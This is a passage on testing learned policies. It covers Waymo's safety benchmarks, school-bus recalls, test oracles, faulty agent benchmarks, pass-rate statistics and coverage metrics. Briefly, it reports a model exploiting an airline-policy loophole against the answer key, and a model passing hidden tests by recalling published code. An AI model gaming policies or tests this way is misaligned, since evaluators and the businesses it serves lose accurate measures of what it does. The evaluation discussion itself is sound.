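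In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts. According to Waymo, ReD also models how a driver revises expectations as events unfold, handles uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also represent a driver who slows down early enough to avoid the conflict. It runs without human annotation, so it could be applied to thousands of scenarios.

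ReD removes NIEON's advantage of hindsight. This makes ReD more realistic but could also make it easier to beat, depending on how Waymo sets its other parameters. Waymo designed the standard it has to pass, so it matters that outsiders can check the benchmark using the research code, which Waymo has released for noncommercial use.

### Sixteen reconstructed conflicts

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated ten years of fatal crashes from the area around Chandler where Waymo operates. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with Waymo's software. The software got into 16 conflicts and prevented a collision in 12 of them. In the same conflicts, the NIEON human driver model prevented 10 collisions, made five less severe, and failed to reduce the severity of one.

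A difference of two conflicts out of 16 is, on its own, weak evidence that the software is better than NIEON. The estimated injury risk is more informative because it also reflects collisions that became less severe. Waymo's software removed 93 percent of the risk of serious injury, and NIEON removed 84 percent. Scanlon and colleagues report that the software had the lower risk in every simulated event.

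The comparison starts when the conflict begins. NIEON starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it also benefits from any caution the software showed beforehand. The comparison therefore isolates the emergency response, as intended, but does not measure overall driving ability.

Employees of Waymo, the developer, reconstructed the crashes, built the reference driver, supplied the software and ran the simulations. The findings are older than the publication date suggests, since Kusano and colleagues cited the 84 percent figure in 2022. Because the study uses fatal crashes, it is a good test of severe emergencies but not of ordinary driving.

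### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) contains the version for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. *ADS* (2026) contains a companion version that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

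Manufacturers must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life, and auditors must inspect it. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulations are credible. They use this evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also fit a data recorder, monitor the vehicles in use and report how they perform. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the vehicles have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

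Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, explained in March that the rules rely more on these systems, arguments and reports than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. This is unusual for vehicle standards. A braking rule, for example, can specify a speed and a maximum stopping distance, which testers can check on a track.

It is reasonable to treat automated driving differently, because a fixed list of scenarios that suits a highway system would be a poor test of a taxi in a crowded city center. Neurohr and colleagues add that traffic keeps changing, with new kinds of vehicles, new laws and human drivers who adapt to automated vehicles. A list that is complete when written may be incomplete when the cars go into service, so the researchers consider constant monitoring inevitable. Developers would also be tempted to train on a published list, with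 the risks that Luz de Araujo and Roth found in language models.

With a safety case, however, the outcome depends more on judgment. The manufacturer writes the ​case and chooses much of the evidence, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same document. A fixed test is narrow, but a failure is clear. A safety case can also include a suite of scenario tests whose results an authority examines.

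### Crash rates and stopped school buses

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
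| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, so chance can't explain the difference. There were 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

These figures also come from the developer, but they are easier to check than the simulations because Waymo uses crash reports that it has to file with the federal government and publishes the underlying data. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human rate for any injury accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody records how many miles attentive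 drivers cover. This is therefore a lower standard than NIEON. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, which is consistent with RAND's calculation.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behavior to two features of the software. One makes the car keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and had not caused this problem before. A release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, then changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. As a result, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and made it drive on to get out of the way.

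The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo in October after an incident in Atlanta. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered it very likely that there had been other incidents. By November 24, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

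Waymo updated its cars between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The crash rates don't include these incidents because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. Even if the release had caused crashes, they would have been hard to spot in the overall rate. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, or about 7 percent of the total miles through June 2026. If injury crashes had doubled during those weeks, the overall rate would be about 0.71 per million miles instead of 0.67. Waymo combines all software releases in one figure because results from smaller portions of the data would be less certain. This is sensible for judging the service as a whole, but it makes a fault introduced by a single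 update hard to detect.

Waymo mentioned both kinds of evidence when it announced the recall. In a statement printed in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, and it presented the recall as part of maintaining high safety standards. A fleet can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still break a rule that protects children.

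The rule would make a simple behavioral test, in which the car must stay where it is until the lights are off and the stop arm is back in. The test needs no reference driver, because any driver can do this and the law requires it. Engineers could also catch this kind of fault by rerunning a test suite on every new version, since it appeared with one particular release. But a test that ended as soon as the car had stopped would have recorded a pass, because the cars typically slowed or stopped correctly and then set off too early.

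Waymo's results from Collision Avoidance Testing do not show how its vehicles behave around school buses, since that program covers emergencies that other road users cause, and a bus picking up children is not an emergency. Waymo may have tested for stopped buses elsewhere, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the program as one of several that use scenarios.

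### Incidents after the fix

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

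This failure differed from the one in the recall report because the car waited until a person gave it wrong information. On public roads, the software works together with remote assistants, so testing the software alone requires an assumption about what the assistant will answer. If the scenario had included a correct answer, the car might have passed. A more demanding test would supply a wrong answer and check whether the car acts on it even when its own cameras show otherwise. Judging by the other five vehicles, the average driver can be a low standard, at least at this bus stop.

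On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the new software. NHTSA refers to a large number of incidents, but the total is not public, and the query is not a finding against Waymo, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes.

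Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

Both statements can be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period after the fix includes most of a school year. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of school, most would have occurred after the fix, even though the number per week had fallen by more than half. The fix would have helped but not solved the problem.

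Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A car gets a citation only if someone sees or films the violation and the authorities act on it, and the months since March include the summer vacation, when few school buses run. The most useful figure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car drove on, before and after the fix. This would also be an average, but only over these encounters.

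Waymo also recalled its software in the spring of 2026 because cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that several cars had already driven past ramp closures into such zones. While it worked on a fix, Waymo restricted freeway driving, in effect shrinking its operational design domain. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so a crash in one of these freeway zones would not have counted.

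## Deciding what counts as a pass

It is easy to grade how a car responds to a stopped school bus, because the law specifies what the car must do. For most behavioral tests, no law defines the correct behavior, so somebody has to decide what passes. That decision, called the oracle, is usually recorded in a column of labels or a few lines of code that readers of the results never see. If it is wrong, the test fails good behavior or passes bad behavior.

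### Where a verdict gets its authority

Most oracles for learned policies are of five kinds:

| Oracle | Example | The verdict is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | "This was a good flight" is positive | the label is wrong |
| Relation between outputs | Swapping one place name for another leaves the label unchanged | the change does matter |
| Domain rule | A car stays put while a school bus has its stop arm out | the rule has exceptions that the author forgot |
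| Reference performer | Waymo's software causes no more collisions than NIEON | the reference is too weak or too strong |
| List of acceptable behaviors | "The food is not poor" may be positive or neutral | the list omits a reasonable behavior or includes a bad one |

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, review 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for ordinary software. They distinguish where a verdict gets its authority from how it is computed. Their running example is a program that recognizes leap years, run on 1900, which was not a leap year. A tester who takes the current code as the authority will accept whatever it returns. The resulting test catches later changes, but if the code already gets 1900 wrong, the test will require the wrong answer. The same problem arises when a developer requires a new version of a policy to match the recorded behavior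 of the last one.

Using a language model as the judge settles how the verdict is computed but not what counts as a pass. A judge model given an airline's refund rules can apply them, but one asked only whether an agent "behaved well" relies on whatever it learned in training, which nobody can inspect. Just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reach a verdict without any specification.

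Even a written answer key can be unreliable. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks. On the sound tasks, accuracy was much higher and the agents' confidence matched their success better. The errors had distorted both the pass rate and how well confidence appeared to match success, because an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

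### Rules for an agent that plans ahead

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList to an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game built on StarCraft 2. Each player has a base at one end of each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds the players buy buildings, which produce troops that march down the lane and fight automatically. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If no base has been destroyed after 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

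The agent chooses its purchases by looking two waves ahead. For each promising combination of its own and the enemy's purchases, a learned model predicts the next state of the game, and another estimates the chance of winning from there. Lam and colleagues assume that the search procedure itself is sound, so any mistake must come from these learned predictions. They store the predictions in a database and let a tester write rules that the predictions should never, or hardly ever, break. There are three classes:

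- A static state rule applies to a single predicted state. For example, troops of some type cannot be on the field unless their owner has a building that produces them.
- A transition rule applies to a state and the one predicted to follow it. For example, a base's health can never rise.
- A symmetry rule compares a prediction with the prediction for a mirrored situation. If the top and bottom lanes trade places, the chances of winning in each lane should trade places too.

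The tester reads the agent's internal predictions instead of watching what it does, so strictly speaking these aren't behavioral tests. The oracles are still familiar, since static and transition rules are domain rules and symmetry rules are metamorphic.

The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against various opponents. Its developers picked one game that it lost, with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions, and applied their rules. In 26,540 of those transitions, about a quarter, the health of the enemy's top base rose, which is impossible. The agent's own top base gained health in another 2,403. The agent also predicted 663 states containing an immortal, one of the three kinds of troops, although nobody owned a building that could produce it. Its predictions broke the same rule only twice for banelings, which are cheaper and which the agent buys more often. The developers suspect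 that the agent had too little experience with immortals. A developer can act on that diagnosis, but could not have reached it from a win rate.

It is less clear how much the impossible predictions matter. An agent with such a poor grasp of the game still won most of the time, perhaps because the search only compares options, and an error that affects all of them equally leaves the ranking alone. Lam and colleagues did not run the same rules on games the agent won, so they cannot say whether these errors contributed to the defeat. Tolerance matters too. In an illustration of their software, a predicted rise from 1,991 to 1,994 points of health counts as a flaw, on a scale that ends at 2,000. (The 26,540 cases include only rises that they consider non-trivial.)

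They also studied how well people write such rules. Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning, but had never seen the game, received a half-hour tutorial and then wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The research team judged 98 of these sound, meaning they follow from the rules of the game, so any violation is a real error. Another 12 describe only what usually happens, so a violation is suspicious but not necessarily an error. For instance, one participant wrote that if the agent has banelings and the enemy has bought no buildings for immortals, the enemy's base must lose health. The remaining 16 were wrong.

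About one test rule in eight would have produced only false alarms. The team could identify these because it had built the game, Tug-of-War, which has exact rules. Polite customer service and considerate driving have no such exact rules, so a wrong test rule could stay in a suite for years. But about two thirds of the usable test rules were not variations on examples the students had seen, and some took a form the researchers had not thought of. The most common type, with 61 rules, covered errors of cause and effect, such as predicting victory for a player whose base is already destroyed.

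### Tests that nobody can pass

Some tests fail every policy because nothing could pass them, like the Breakout ball that bounces sideways forever. The filter that Betten and colleagues use against such tests rests on a difficulty score. With *m* policies, and with O(x, π) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the score of a situation *x* is

difficulty(x) = S · (O(x, π₁) + … + O(x, πₘ)) / m,

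where S is 1 if at least one policy passes and 0 if none does. Suppose five policies try a situation. If three fail, the score is 3/5 = 0.6, and if four fail it is 0.8. If all five fail, S is 0 and so is the score. A situation that every policy passes also scores 0, so the formula treats the trivial and the apparently impossible alike and keeps neither.

In Betten and colleagues' experiments with four simplified Atari games, a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. Roughly 40 to 90 percent of the candidate situations were passed by at least one of 15 strong policies, depending on the game and on the program that proposed the situations. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the others are unsolvable. That is plausible for a spaceship about to be hit from every side, but all of their policies learned with the same algorithm. A situation that a person could handle but that defeats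 every policy trained this way would also score 0, and it would be the most valuable test. Adding policies trained with the same algorithm helps only a little in telling such situations apart from unsolvable ones.

A direct demonstration that a test can be passed is better, where someone can provide one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for every task, one that passes all the checks. It also warns that if a current model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. For a car, a short calculation of braking distance can show that a test is passable. Knott and colleagues used their planner for this in Overcooked.

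The opposite fault is a test that requires no skill to pass. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench's airline tasks with an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38 percent of them, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the airline does not allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is that nothing changes, so an agent that does nothing passes. Running one policy that does nothing and another that acts at random is an easy way to find such tests.

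Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports, and a repair passes if it satisfies the tests that programmers wrote to accompany the original repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of them. For example, one set of tests fails unless the program contains a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. The share for the whole benchmark is lower, since the company picked problems that its model had trouble with, but the 82 faulty problems alone are about a sixth of the 500.

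OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. By then the best models were passing 80.3 percent of the public tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI found another explanation in the older benchmark, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible from the description alone. In at least one of them, it recalled details of the published software that the hidden tests checked for.

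Both benchmarks took their tests from projects where the tests were written to check one programmer's particular repair. Someone who writes a test for a learned policy from scratch can avoid that problem, but still has to imagine solutions other than their own.

### Situations with several reasonable actions

When two Overcooked agents meet in a corridor that only one can pass through, either may back out. A test that requires the tested agent to back out will fail an agent that sensibly goes first because its partner is closer to the exit. Knott and colleagues dropped situations without an obviously right move, and Anthropic similarly advises checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict.

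Testing only situations with a single right move keeps verdicts fair, but it excludes the corridor, where the right move depends on what the other cook does. A bad partner causes the most trouble in situations like this, and without the corridor the suite can't catch an agent that neither advances nor retreats. People who disagree about the best action can often still agree on which actions are bad.

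One remedy is to grade the result, so that the agent passes if both cooks are through the corridor within, say, 20 steps, whoever went first. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to list every end state that a successful agent could reach. Anthropic has found that tests of the exact sequence of steps are too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent. One of the checks had rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". The score rose to 95 percent after a researcher fixed the benchmark's faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

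A test that grades the result still needs a definition of a good result. In a flight-booking task, the same model failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the one in the answer key. Anthropic considers the model's solution better, but the airline might not, and an agent working for the airline arguably should fail for using the loophole.

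Checking only the result also lets bad methods through, such as the agents that repeat a database change without checking whether the first attempt worked. A sensible compromise is to accept any route to an acceptable result unless it breaks one of a few rules about forbidden steps. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) similarly writes its rules as relations between states and actions, without assuming that any one action is correct. But accepting a wider range of behavior means a poor policy will pass by luck more often, which is another reason to try the suite on a random policy.

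### How many passes are enough

Suppose the oracle is right and a policy passes a test in 45 of 50 rollouts. The observed rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could be quite different. The usual formula, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 82 to 98 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula is unreliable for small samples. If all 50 rollouts pass, it gives a standard error of zero, as though the policy could never fail. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate *p* in *n* rollouts runs between

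[ p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95 percent Wilson interval for the pass rate is 79 to 96 percent for 45 passes in 50, and 93 to 100 percent for 50 in 50. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that the Wilson interval is among the best for pass-or-fail data.

A developer who wants a verdict has to turn such results into a rule. If the rule is "at least 45 passes in 50", the chance of getting through depends on the policy's true pass rate as follows:

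| True pass rate | Chance of at least 45 passes |
|---|---|
| 85% | 22% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 95% | 96% |

A policy with a true success rate of 85 percent passes the test more than one time in five. If its developer reruns the test after each failure and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing within three attempts is 52 percent, so the rule should state how many attempts are allowed.

The developer could instead require the whole confidence interval to lie above 90 percent. With 50 rollouts, only a perfect record meets this standard, and a policy with a true rate of 95 percent has a perfect record just 8 percent of the time, so the standard would usually reject a good policy. With 500 rollouts, 464 passes are enough, and the same policy would reach that number about 99 percent of the time. Running 500 rollouts is practical in a simulated kitchen but harder in road trials or tests with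 human partners.

Betten and colleagues avoided this kind of uncertainty by fixing the simulator's random numbers. That may not be possible with language models. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the random choice of words. The outcomes still varied. They attributed this to causes such as rounding in the hardware and load on the provider's servers.

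### Combining twenty verdicts into one

A suite's pass rate is an average, so like a mean reward, it doesn't show how failures are spread across tests. In a suite of 20 tests, a policy that fails each test 5 percent of the time has the same 95 percent pass rate as one that always passes 19 tests and always fails the last.

If a policy fails only the test with the school bus, and always fails it, the developer knows what to fix and can keep the cars away from schools in the meantime. Scattered failures don't tell the developer what to fix or avoid. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two cases by computing (2p − 1)² for each test, where *p* is its pass rate, and averaging over the tests. A policy that passes each test 95% of the time scores (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81. A policy that always fails one test and always passes the others scores 1, because the failed test also contributes (2 × 0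 − 1)² = 1. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, so the measure is useful only alongside the pass rate.

A plain pass rate also gives every test the same weight, though developers rarely choose this deliberately. If the developer adds 20 easy variants of tests that the second policy already passes, its pass rate rises to 97.5 percent, even though it still drives past every school bus.

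Must-pass gates prevent good results on other tests from making up for a critical failure. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) proposes blocking the release of a new version if it fails any critical requirement, whatever its other results, and recording any exception with the name of the person who approved it. The proposal has no experiment behind it, but the logic is sound for failures that success elsewhere cannot offset. The critical tests have to be chosen before the results are known, because afterwards people may be tempted to decide that a failed test was less critical.

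A good policy can also fail a gate by chance. If each of the 20 tests requires 45 passes in 50, a policy with a true pass rate of 95 percent on every test gets through all of them only 46 percent of the time. Developers who want many gates need more rollouts per test, or they will block good versions and lose faith in the gates. Even 50 passes in 50 are consistent, by the rule of three, with a true failure rate as high as about 6 percent in the situation tested.

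Severity weights make it possible to keep a single score while counting some failures more than others. Rabanser and colleagues use weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for violations of low, medium and high severity, and define

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

If minor violations have a weight of 0.25 and severe ones a weight of 1, an agent that commits a minor violation in 8 percent of runs scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. An agent that commits a severe violation in 2 percent of runs gets the same score, 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98. Most companies would not regard a leak of customer data as equal to four minor errors, and changing the weights only changes how many minor violations equal a severe one. Perhaps for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard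 constraint. Weights are more useful for deciding which fault to fix first, as long as the developer also knows how often each situation occurs.

The same choice arises inside a single test with many steps. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, describes an office task in which an agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The grader compares one final file with a reference and awards 0 or 1. On the public ranking, a leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1. One task proves little about which model is better, but it shows how much a score can depend on a single comparison. Anthropic recommends partial credit for such tasks, so that an agent that identifies the customer and the problem but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. Partial credit makes sense for measuring progress,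 but it is less suited to a release decision, because the customer gets no refund in either case.

The right threshold also depends on why a test exists. Anthropic distinguishes tests of what an agent cannot yet do well, which should start with a low pass rate, from tests of what earlier versions could already do, which should stay close to 100 percent. A score of 60 percent is encouraging on the first kind of test but alarming on the second, so an average across both has no clear meaning.

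Full reporting gives a pass rate and the number of rollouts for every test, and leaves all of these choices to the reader. It takes more space, and a developer still needs a few gates to decide whether a version ships. But it is the only one of the three methods that shows when a different test starts failing. For example, the old version of an Overcooked agent might fail only one test because it always blocks the corridor, while the new version clears the corridor but fails another test because it ignores an idle partner. Both versions pass 19 tests out of 20, but people who have learned to work around the old fault will run into the new one.

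## What it means for a test suite to cover a policy's behavior

A pass rate describes only the situations in the suite. Twenty passes out of twenty are worth little if every test puts the Overcooked agent in an empty kitchen. Developers therefore also ask how much of a policy's possible behavior their tests have exercised, and they usually answer with a fraction:

coverage = (items that the suite exercises) / (items on the list).

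The items a test suite covers can be lines of code, combinations of road conditions, kinds of scenario or written requirements. Somebody has to draw up the list of items, and a coverage figure can't be interpreted without it. A tester who fills every cell of CheckList's grid has covered ten capabilities and three types of test, but far from all of English.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes two conditions for a usable coverage measure from earlier work on testing robots. The measure must be a percentage, and 100 percent must be achievable in practice. The number of miles driven fails the first condition because it has no upper limit. So does the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many failures exist in total.

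The choice of list can matter more than the amount of testing. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, sort stretches of driving by their features. With three yes-or-no features, such as whether the car turns left, whether there is oncoming traffic and whether a pedestrian crosses, there are 2³ = 8 classes. A single recorded left turn therefore covers one class in eight, or 12.5 percent. They then recorded simulated city traffic, cut it into 113,767 segments and compared the segments with several lists:

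| What the list of classes combines | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Road layout and traffic signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and amount of traffic | 97% |
| Maneuvers and other road users | 72% |
| Road layout, signs, maneuvers and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The driving is the same in every row, yet a manufacturer could truthfully report 100 percent coverage and a critic 26 percent. Adding a yes-or-no feature that never occurred in the recordings, such as a fallen tree, would halve the coverage in any row if the feature could combine with every existing class.

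The list of all features leaves 3,702 classes unseen, and some of them may be impossible. Schallau and colleagues calculate how many combinations their rules permit, which is an upper limit on how many can occur on a road. If the list includes impossible classes, no amount of driving will bring coverage to 100 percent. (The recordings are also less varied than their total of 1,104 hours suggests. They come from 100 simulations of five minutes each, in which every vehicle took a turn as the one under study.)

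### Lines of code and neurons

Programmers have long measured code coverage, most simply as the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Full coverage does not guarantee that every line is correct, but a line that never runs is untested, so programmers can at least use the measure to find gaps in their tests.

Code coverage reveals almost no gaps in the tests of a neural network. The code multiplies the input by large tables of learned numbers, and practically the same lines run whether the picture shows an empty road or a child, so one test can execute nearly all of them. The differences in behavior come from the learned numbers, which code coverage doesn't measure.

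*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons, the small units that make up a network. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* on some test) / (all neurons).

By this measure, even 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. The images seem to have left the rest of each network untested. Researchers soon added stricter versions of the measure, which *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews. Some also require tests that push neurons to unusually high or low outputs.

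However, full neuron coverage guarantees very little. Suppose a network has only two neurons, one that responds to rain and one that responds to cyclists. A test with rain and a separate test with a cyclist bring coverage to 100 percent, but the suite never tests a cyclist in the rain. An active neuron also does not show that the network's answer was right.

In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared two ways of generating test inputs. One method changed inputs to raise neuron coverage. The other used the network's gradient, which shows how to change an input to increase the network's error most quickly. The gradient method found more defects, and retraining on its inputs made the networks more robust. *D-Score* (2023) summarizes other evaluations in which higher neuron coverage came with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more lopsided mix of predicted labels. Strange inputs are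 an easy way to activate idle neurons, so a suite built to raise coverage can end up with inputs unlike anything the network will meet in use.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated Yan and colleagues' comparison and confirmed that the coverage method was less effective than gradient methods. They also found that retraining with gradient methods did not repair the defects that the coverage method had uncovered. A developer might therefore reasonably use the coverage method as one search tool among several, but a high coverage score is poor evidence that a test suite is thorough.

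Researchers have only recently begun to examine neuron coverage on language models. A neuron in such a model produces an output for every word or word fragment. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) defines a neuron as active if any of these outputs reaches the threshold. A longer text gives each neuron more chances to reach it, so padding the test questions could raise coverage without testing any new skill. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

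### Combinations of conditions

Instead of looking inside the network, testers can list the conditions outside it. Suppose a car's behavior may depend on rain, darkness and whether the person crossing is on foot or on a bicycle. With two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Weather | Light | Person crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | On foot |
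| Dry | Night | On a bicycle |
| Rain | Day | On a bicycle |
| Rain | Night | On foot |

The four tests include rain at night, a cyclist at night, and a cyclist in the rain, but none has a cyclist on a rainy night. A car that fails only then would pass all four.

As the number of conditions grows, testing every pair of values instead of every full combination avoids more tests but leaves more combinations untested. Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 cases. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five factors and 4 × 4 = 16 ways to set them, which makes 160 pairs. Each test sets all five factors, so it covers 10 pairs. Sixteen tests can cover all 160 if no pair occurs twice, and mathematicians know how to construct such a set.

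There are also 10 ways to choose three factors, each with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 settings, for a total of 640 triples. Each test covers 10 of them. No triple occurs in more than one of the sixteen tests, because no pair does. The suite therefore covers 160 of the 640 triples and misses three quarters of the possible failures that require three particular values.

| Combinations to cover | Number on the list | Fewest tests that cover them all |
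|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 160 | 16 |
| Three factors | 640 | 64 |
| Four factors | 1,280 | 256 |
| All five factors | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If the policy is deterministic and passes all sixteen tests, no two values are enough on their own to make it fail. Sixteen random tests could not guarantee this, because they have about a 64 percent chance of including any given pair. The carefully built suite is only slightly more likely than random tests to include a given triple, at 25 percent compared with about 22 percent.

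Coverage of this kind is common for self-driving cars. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, report that developers mostly check one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three at most. This is sensible if failures have simple causes. That is less certain for learned policies than for ordinary programs, because no programmer wrote the conditions under which a learned policy changes its behavior. A tester who suspects that rain, darkness and cyclists interact can at least cover all 64 combinations of those three factors.

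Even all 1,024 cases do not fully cover the policy's behavior. The four values of a factor such as speed are samples from a continuous range, and the policy may fail between them. A stochastic policy may also pass a case once and fail it the next time.

### Scenarios, situations and requirements

Tahir and Alexander (2020), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, collected papers published up to August 2019 and found 26 that tested autonomous vehicles or similar systems with some form of coverage. Twelve of them never explicitly named their criterion, so the reviewers had to infer it. They sorted the papers into three groups:

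| Criterion | What the list contains | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement coverage | Written requirements, each with a standard for acceptable behavior | 12 |
| Scenario coverage | Predefined courses of events, such as a lane change | 8 |
| Situation coverage | Circumstances inside or outside the vehicle that it could face | 6 |

When a paper doesn't name its coverage criterion, readers can't tell what its tests left out. Tahir and Alexander mainly object that researchers use different words for the same procedures. Not naming the criterion also causes a more practical problem, because regulators can't compare two test suites without knowing what each was meant to cover.

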